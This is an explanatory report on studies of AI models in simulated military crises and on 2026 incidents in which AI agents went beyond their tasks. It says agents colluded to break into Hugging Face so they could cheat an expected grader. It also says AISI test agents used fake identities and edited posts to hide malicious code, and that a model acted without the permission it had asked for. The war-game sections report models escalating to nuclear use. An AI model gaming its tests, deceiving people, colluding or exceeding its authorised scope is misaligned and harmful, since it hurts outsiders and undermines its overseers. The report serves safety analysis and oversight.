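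None of the models made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind. The rules help to explain this, because whichever side took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brought a further advantage. Both sides lost forces, but civilian deaths didn't count towards victory. A model trying to win had good reason to escalate, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to consider the people living there.

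The games are also a small test of whether copies of the same model refrain from attacking each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. Two copies of Claude escalated quickly, and their game ended in seven turns. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed, but being copies was evidently not enough to prevent conflict.

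In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models separate questions instead of having them play a game, and found much less use of nuclear weapons. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and at Scale AI, which builds planning systems for the US military. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered many versions of each, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

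The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of these answers. They recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games had about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and pressure from an opponent that is also escalating. When one of Payne's models took a nuclear action, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

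### Strikes on civilian targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how many civilians the models would have harmed, which neither of the studies above did. In Drinkall's adapted version of Rivera and colleagues' game, six unnamed countries fought an air war over 14 turns, with up to three actions each per turn. He ran it 90 times with three models, and set it in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

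Five of the 30 actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The laws of war forbid these under the principle of distinction, which requires armies to aim only at military targets. Another five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as a port or a power station, which both soldiers and civilians use. These can be legal if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive.

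Drinkall counted both kinds of strike and gave each target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks. A power station counts as 10 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. He also recorded the deadliest strike in each run.

| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian target hit | 67% | About a third | 17% |
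| Strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The last two rows cover civilian and dual-use targets together. For all three models combined, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 early in the game to 27.7 late. A single-question test would miss this increase. The choice of model mattered more than the region, but with 30 runs per model, some of the differences between models could be due to chance. For instance, the study can't establish that GPT-4o hit civilian targets more often than Gemini did.

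The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a run. If they chose at random, they would hit about 42 civilian targets and 42 dual-use ones. Even the worst model hit only three or four civilian targets, so all three models strongly avoided them. They avoided dual-use targets much less strongly, and didn't differ significantly in how often they hit them.

Strikes on dual-use targets may matter more for most bystanders, because a model that attacks no hospitals can still cut power to a dozen of them by striking a power station. The figure of 10 deaths for a power station comes from reported casualties in past attacks, so it presumably leaves out patients who die during the blackout that follows. It also doesn't vary with the time of day or the number of people living nearby.

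The list of actions may have encouraged violence too, since half of them were military strikes. Drinkall acknowledges this and treats his figures as a way to compare models, not as a forecast. Using his 17% or 67% to estimate how often a real conflict would hit civilians would therefore be a mistake. But an army choosing between these three models would have reason to avoid LLaMA-3.1.

### Changing the instructions

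If wording can make a model more aggressive, it might also make a model more careful. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this by replaying the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B. They changed either the instructions or the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and ran each version ten times.

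| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| 50 words of advice about escalation | Not reported exactly | 8% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

General advice about escalation had little effect, but telling the model to work out how to de-escalate before it acted more than halved its escalation score and ended its use of nuclear weapons. The model still escalated with this instruction, and its score reached 6.5 by the last day, compared with 11.1 for the unchanged model.

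Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model. They chose it as a hard test because it had little safety training, but a stronger model could respond differently. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have had an excellent score. GPT-5.2 kept losing in Payne's games when it showed restraint, and an army that kept losing might drop the instruction to look for ways to de-escalate. The enemy doesn't have to use that instruction either, and anyone could instead tell a model to look for ways to win.

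Asking a model for restraint can fail when restraint is one goal among several. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) told models that the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American troops, limit damage to their ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with these priorities in its briefing than without them, and GPT-4 became less likely to order its forces to hold fire. The models may have followed the ranking and given the first two priorities more weight, but a commander who included the third would probably have expected more caution.

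A lower temperature makes answers more predictable but not necessarily safer. At a temperature of 1, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five attempts for only 43% of escalation questions. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, while Claude never recommended using them.

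Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by at most about eight percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect, with the share averaging 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference could reflect bias or real differences in policy, since some nuclear states openly threaten to strike first. Either way, results for an invented country may not apply to a real one.

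### How people play the same crisis

A model that escalates in 20% of crises would be an improvement if human leaders did so in 40%. Most of these studies had no human players, so they can't make that comparison. Lamparth and colleagues, however, had 214 national security experts play in 48 teams. Their crisis involved an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and an American AI weapon that misfired and killed some of the boats' crew. The game had two rounds and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

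Three models simulated teams of experts facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as people did, while GPT-4 matched people on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The newer models were therefore no closer to people, though finding no difference doesn't prove that models and people behave alike.

The models were more aggressive than people in only some respects. In the first round, they were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired at, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets automatically. The second round showed no clear pattern. Payne's summary, that the study found the models significantly more aggressive than people, overstates these results.

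The models were poor at imitating how people disagree. Lamparth and colleagues describe the simulated discussions as having a "farcical harmony", and making all the players pacifists or all of them aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In a real meeting, someone might object to bombing a power station because there is a hospital next to it. An army that replaced the meeting with a simulated one could miss that objection without realizing it.

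Human games are also limited because the players know that nobody will die, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. They are still better than no comparison, and a version of Drinkall's air war with human players would show whether people hit fewer power stations than the models did.

### Advising and commanding

In most of these games the model's choice takes effect immediately, but in a real crisis a model would more likely advise an official. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on human involvement in military decisions more broadly. The US military already has a prototype, Thunderforge, that uses language models to help draft operations plans under human oversight.

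Human control helps only if officials are willing and able to reject a model's bad advice. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials with too much information to read may start following the advice with little thought, which would leave the model effectively in charge.

As an invented example, suppose a model recommends a needlessly dangerous step in 2% of consultations, and the official rejects 95% of those recommendations. One consultation in 1,000 then leads to such a step. In a crisis with a deadline, the model might recommend such a step 10% of the time and a hurried official might reject only half of those recommendations, so 50 consultations in 1,000 would lead to one. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a model's advice could get worse when people have the least time to check it.

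A fixed list of actions also hides some of the advice a model might give. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, where the original choices were only to cooperate or not, the models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperating on certain conditions every time. Two sides would need conditional deals to avoid a damaging fight, so a study that leaves them out may make models look worse at keeping the peace than they are.

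Developers have since released newer models than any in these studies, so rankings of particular models go out of date quickly. A military version with its own instructions and data could also behave differently. Escalation has appeared in models from 2023 through to those in Payne's games, so it would be unwise to assume that the next generation will be free of it. An army can test the system it plans to use in simulated crises, with its own officers taking the advice. It can then count how many power stations and hospitals they hit with and without the model's help.

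## What tests and incidents show about harm to outsiders

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers several times without anyone telling them to. These cases help show whether agents keep to the targets people give them. That is one part of the danger to bystanders, because an agent that goes beyond its targets in a test might do the same in a conflict with another AI system. The cases can't show how often such a conflict would harm bystanders such as hospitals, because in most of them the agents were trying to finish a task and had no AI opponent.

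### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI later published a technical report on what went wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after spending six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

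The trouble had started in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal service. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

It then launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. On 8 July one of them started a new message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

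On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the public internet and shared them on the board. The next day, a Saturday, agents began copying private data from Hugging Face, and then ran their own commands on its servers. Within 13 hours of taking over one server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part. Many stopped at the same time early on Sunday, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on Monday.

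Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. This rate describes agents that had found hundreds of others already working together, not AI agents in general. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched, and most of the others never found the board.

### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and nobody had a grievance against Hugging Face. Many agents had no honest way to pass. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its exercises can't be solved with the specified flaw. Agents soon found another way to work out the hidden codes, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated examiner to read the record of their work and fail them for using it.

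Wijk and colleagues think the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how this examiner worked. OpenAI puts more weight on another motive, finding material that would help with the exercises, including solutions. OpenAI was not using an examiner of this kind, so an agent could have passed by handing in the code.

In their reasoning, the agents described the attack as outside their task, and even as unethical. They joined anyway because the results might help everyone on the board and because they were generally inclined to help each other. Some agents that were running out of time agreed to experiments that risked failing their own exercise, to gather information for the rest. Near-copies of a model might refrain from fighting each other, as the section on bargaining suggested, but here their effective cooperation harmed an outsider.

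### What it cost, and who noticed

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private collections of code and took passwords for several other services, according to OpenAI. They also drafted a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change was never put into use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. According to Elastic, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents opened was solutions to hacking exercises, in five datasets. If the agents had altered a popular model, they could have harmed anyone who downloaded it.

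The attack had other victims. The agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored stolen material in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI doesn't name. If Hugging Face had been using a defensive AI that struck back at the source of an attack, the AI might have hit Modal's customer, whose only involvement was leaving an application exposed.

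When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible or which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, when the two companies compared stolen passwords.

Hugging Face had discovered the break-in using AI that sorts security alerts. After commercial models refused to help, it analysed the attack with an open-weight model, and says the analysis took hours instead of days. It closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, told the police and advised its users to replace their access keys. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July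 and shut down the research model and closely related models over the following days.

### The UK tests

A week later, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. The agents took 19 actions against outsiders, spread across 10 of the runs.

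The most serious case was an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can use and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It then created several fake online identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

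AISI noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. In one case, a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in a secure environment.

The totals don't show the large differences between models. The number of Mythos 5 runs in the table follows from AISI's statement that only one of the 10 runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

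| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Even the 21% should be read with care, because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reports that seven of the 19 actions came from a single run. It adds that none of the Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions solved the exercise, so the agents gained nothing from those actions.

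AISI's instructions were partly to blame. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the exercise. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks to attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but Out-Law notes that AISI hadn't told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But a human security tester would hardly need to be told not to deceive strangers, and in some runs the agents did so even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

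### What the Astra percentages count

AISI then tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulations and announced on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, which is how NotPetya got into Ukrainian companies. According to The Next Web, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

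Both figures are shares of simulated runs with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, so they don't give the chance that a customer's agent will attack somebody. They also can't be compared with the 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the table, which counts runs with any unsanctioned action on the real internet, successful or not. The real maintainer refused, but a simulated one might not, so whether a simulated attack succeeds also depends on how the simulation responds.

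OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and cites a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks done by its staff's coding agents. Both findings could be true, because office work gives an agent less reason to hack anyone than a very hard hacking exercise does. The number of completed attacks also depends on both how often a model tries and how good it is at succeeding. Suppose both models tried a supply-chain attack in 35% of runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 18% of its attempts and Astra in 83%, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs.

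That would matter to a developer deciding what to fix, but not much to the people who installed the software. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also reports that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without getting it. An organisation that relies on its agents to ask before taking a dangerous action would need a system that blocks the action until a person answers.

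### Other incidents

According to Anadolu Agency (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The table lists this alongside the Australian Medicare case and the two incidents above.

| Whose agents | Who was affected | What happened | Harm shown | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, from April | Three organisations | Models broke in during tests, and one released a malicious software package | The package ran on 15 systems | Over three months for the earliest |
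| OpenAI's, June | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | An agent got in | It opened non-public files | About three months |
| OpenAI's, July | Hugging Face and users of two other services | Hundreds of agents broke in together | Stolen passwords, code and data | 10 days |
| AISI's test agents, July | Open-source maintainers and others | Agents tried to trick people into accepting or running malicious code | None found | Under two weeks |

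The delays are longest when the organisation running the agents didn't notice for weeks or months. Hugging Face found its intruders within days because it was looking for them. A small clinic might never notice, so its case wouldn't appear in any table. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, though an agent that cheats inside its own test doesn't necessarily affect anyone outside it.

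### Agents with opposed goals

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 put AI agents with opposed goals on a shared system and measure what happens to third parties. The closest are the contests between attacking and defending agents described earlier. In the matches run by Balassone and colleagues, 14 of the defenders' 25 successful repairs came with some loss of service, so the defending agent would have harmed anyone relying on the machine. Drinkall's simulated air war counts harm to civilians, but its targets are only items on a list.

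A better experiment would put a simulated hospital's records on the same network as two opposed agents and measure how long the records stay offline. Researchers could repeat it with a warning about the hospital in both agents' instructions, to see whether the warning helps. They would also need runs with only one agent to tell how much of the damage came from the conflict.

The Hugging Face attack gives a little unplanned evidence about conflict between AI systems, because even agents with a common aim got in each other's way. Wijk and colleagues describe how the agents invented rules for sharing equipment that let an agent veto a plan or tell the others to wait. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that its work had been overwritten even though it had told the others to wait. After one agent accidentally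 impersonated another and triggered something nobody wanted, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that they could sign their messages.

On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and crashed it, so a group of AI systems can take down shared infrastructure without anyone intending to. Agents on opposite sides would have even less reason to obey each other's vetoes.

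### Early warning or ordinary security failure

Plenty of evidence supports the view that these cases were ordinary security failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. People had left passwords on the public internet, and Hugging Face's servers had flaws that a human criminal could have used. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes the British case as AISI accidentally attacking other companies while testing models with their safety filters off. On this view, the remedy is to run tests in properly closed environments, with solvable exercises and someone watching.

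The conditions were unusual. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Wijk and colleagues think the company's filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But thieves who steal a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and an army that wants its AI to hack would have to switch off filters like these.

The case for treating these tests as an early warning is that the agents, once they had internet access, recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on. AISI says it had never before seen deception and independent action this clearly in the real world without specific prompting, though it can't tell how far the agents thought they were still in an exercise. Blocking internet access would have stopped the agents in these tests, but many useful jobs require that access, and blocking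 it in tests wouldn't change how agents act in those jobs.

The harm so far has been small, but that is only mildly reassuring. In both July incidents, the agents were mostly seeking information or a way to finish an exercise, and causing damage would have done little to help with either. Agents instructed to cripple a rival could have done far more damage with the access these agents had at Hugging Face. AISI adds that in several of its cases, only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding.

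Most of what is known also comes from the organisations responsible. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, agreed the questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They warn that it may have described the agents' behaviour too charitably. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected the companies of staging the incidents to show off their models. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face discovered it and reported it to the police before knowing who was responsible.

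The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose there were 10 serious incidents in a year. If companies ran agents with internet access a million times that year, the rate would be one incident per 100,000 runs. If they ran them 100 million times, it would be one per 10 million. A company planning 50 million runs next year would expect 500 incidents at the first rate and five at the second.

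Better records could also help show which of the two readings is right. If these were ordinary security failures, incidents should become rarer as developers secure their tests, even while models improve. If the agents' behaviour is the main problem, incidents should keep appearing in everyday use. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones, according to The Decoder. The logs would be much more useful if the companies also published how many times they had run their agents.
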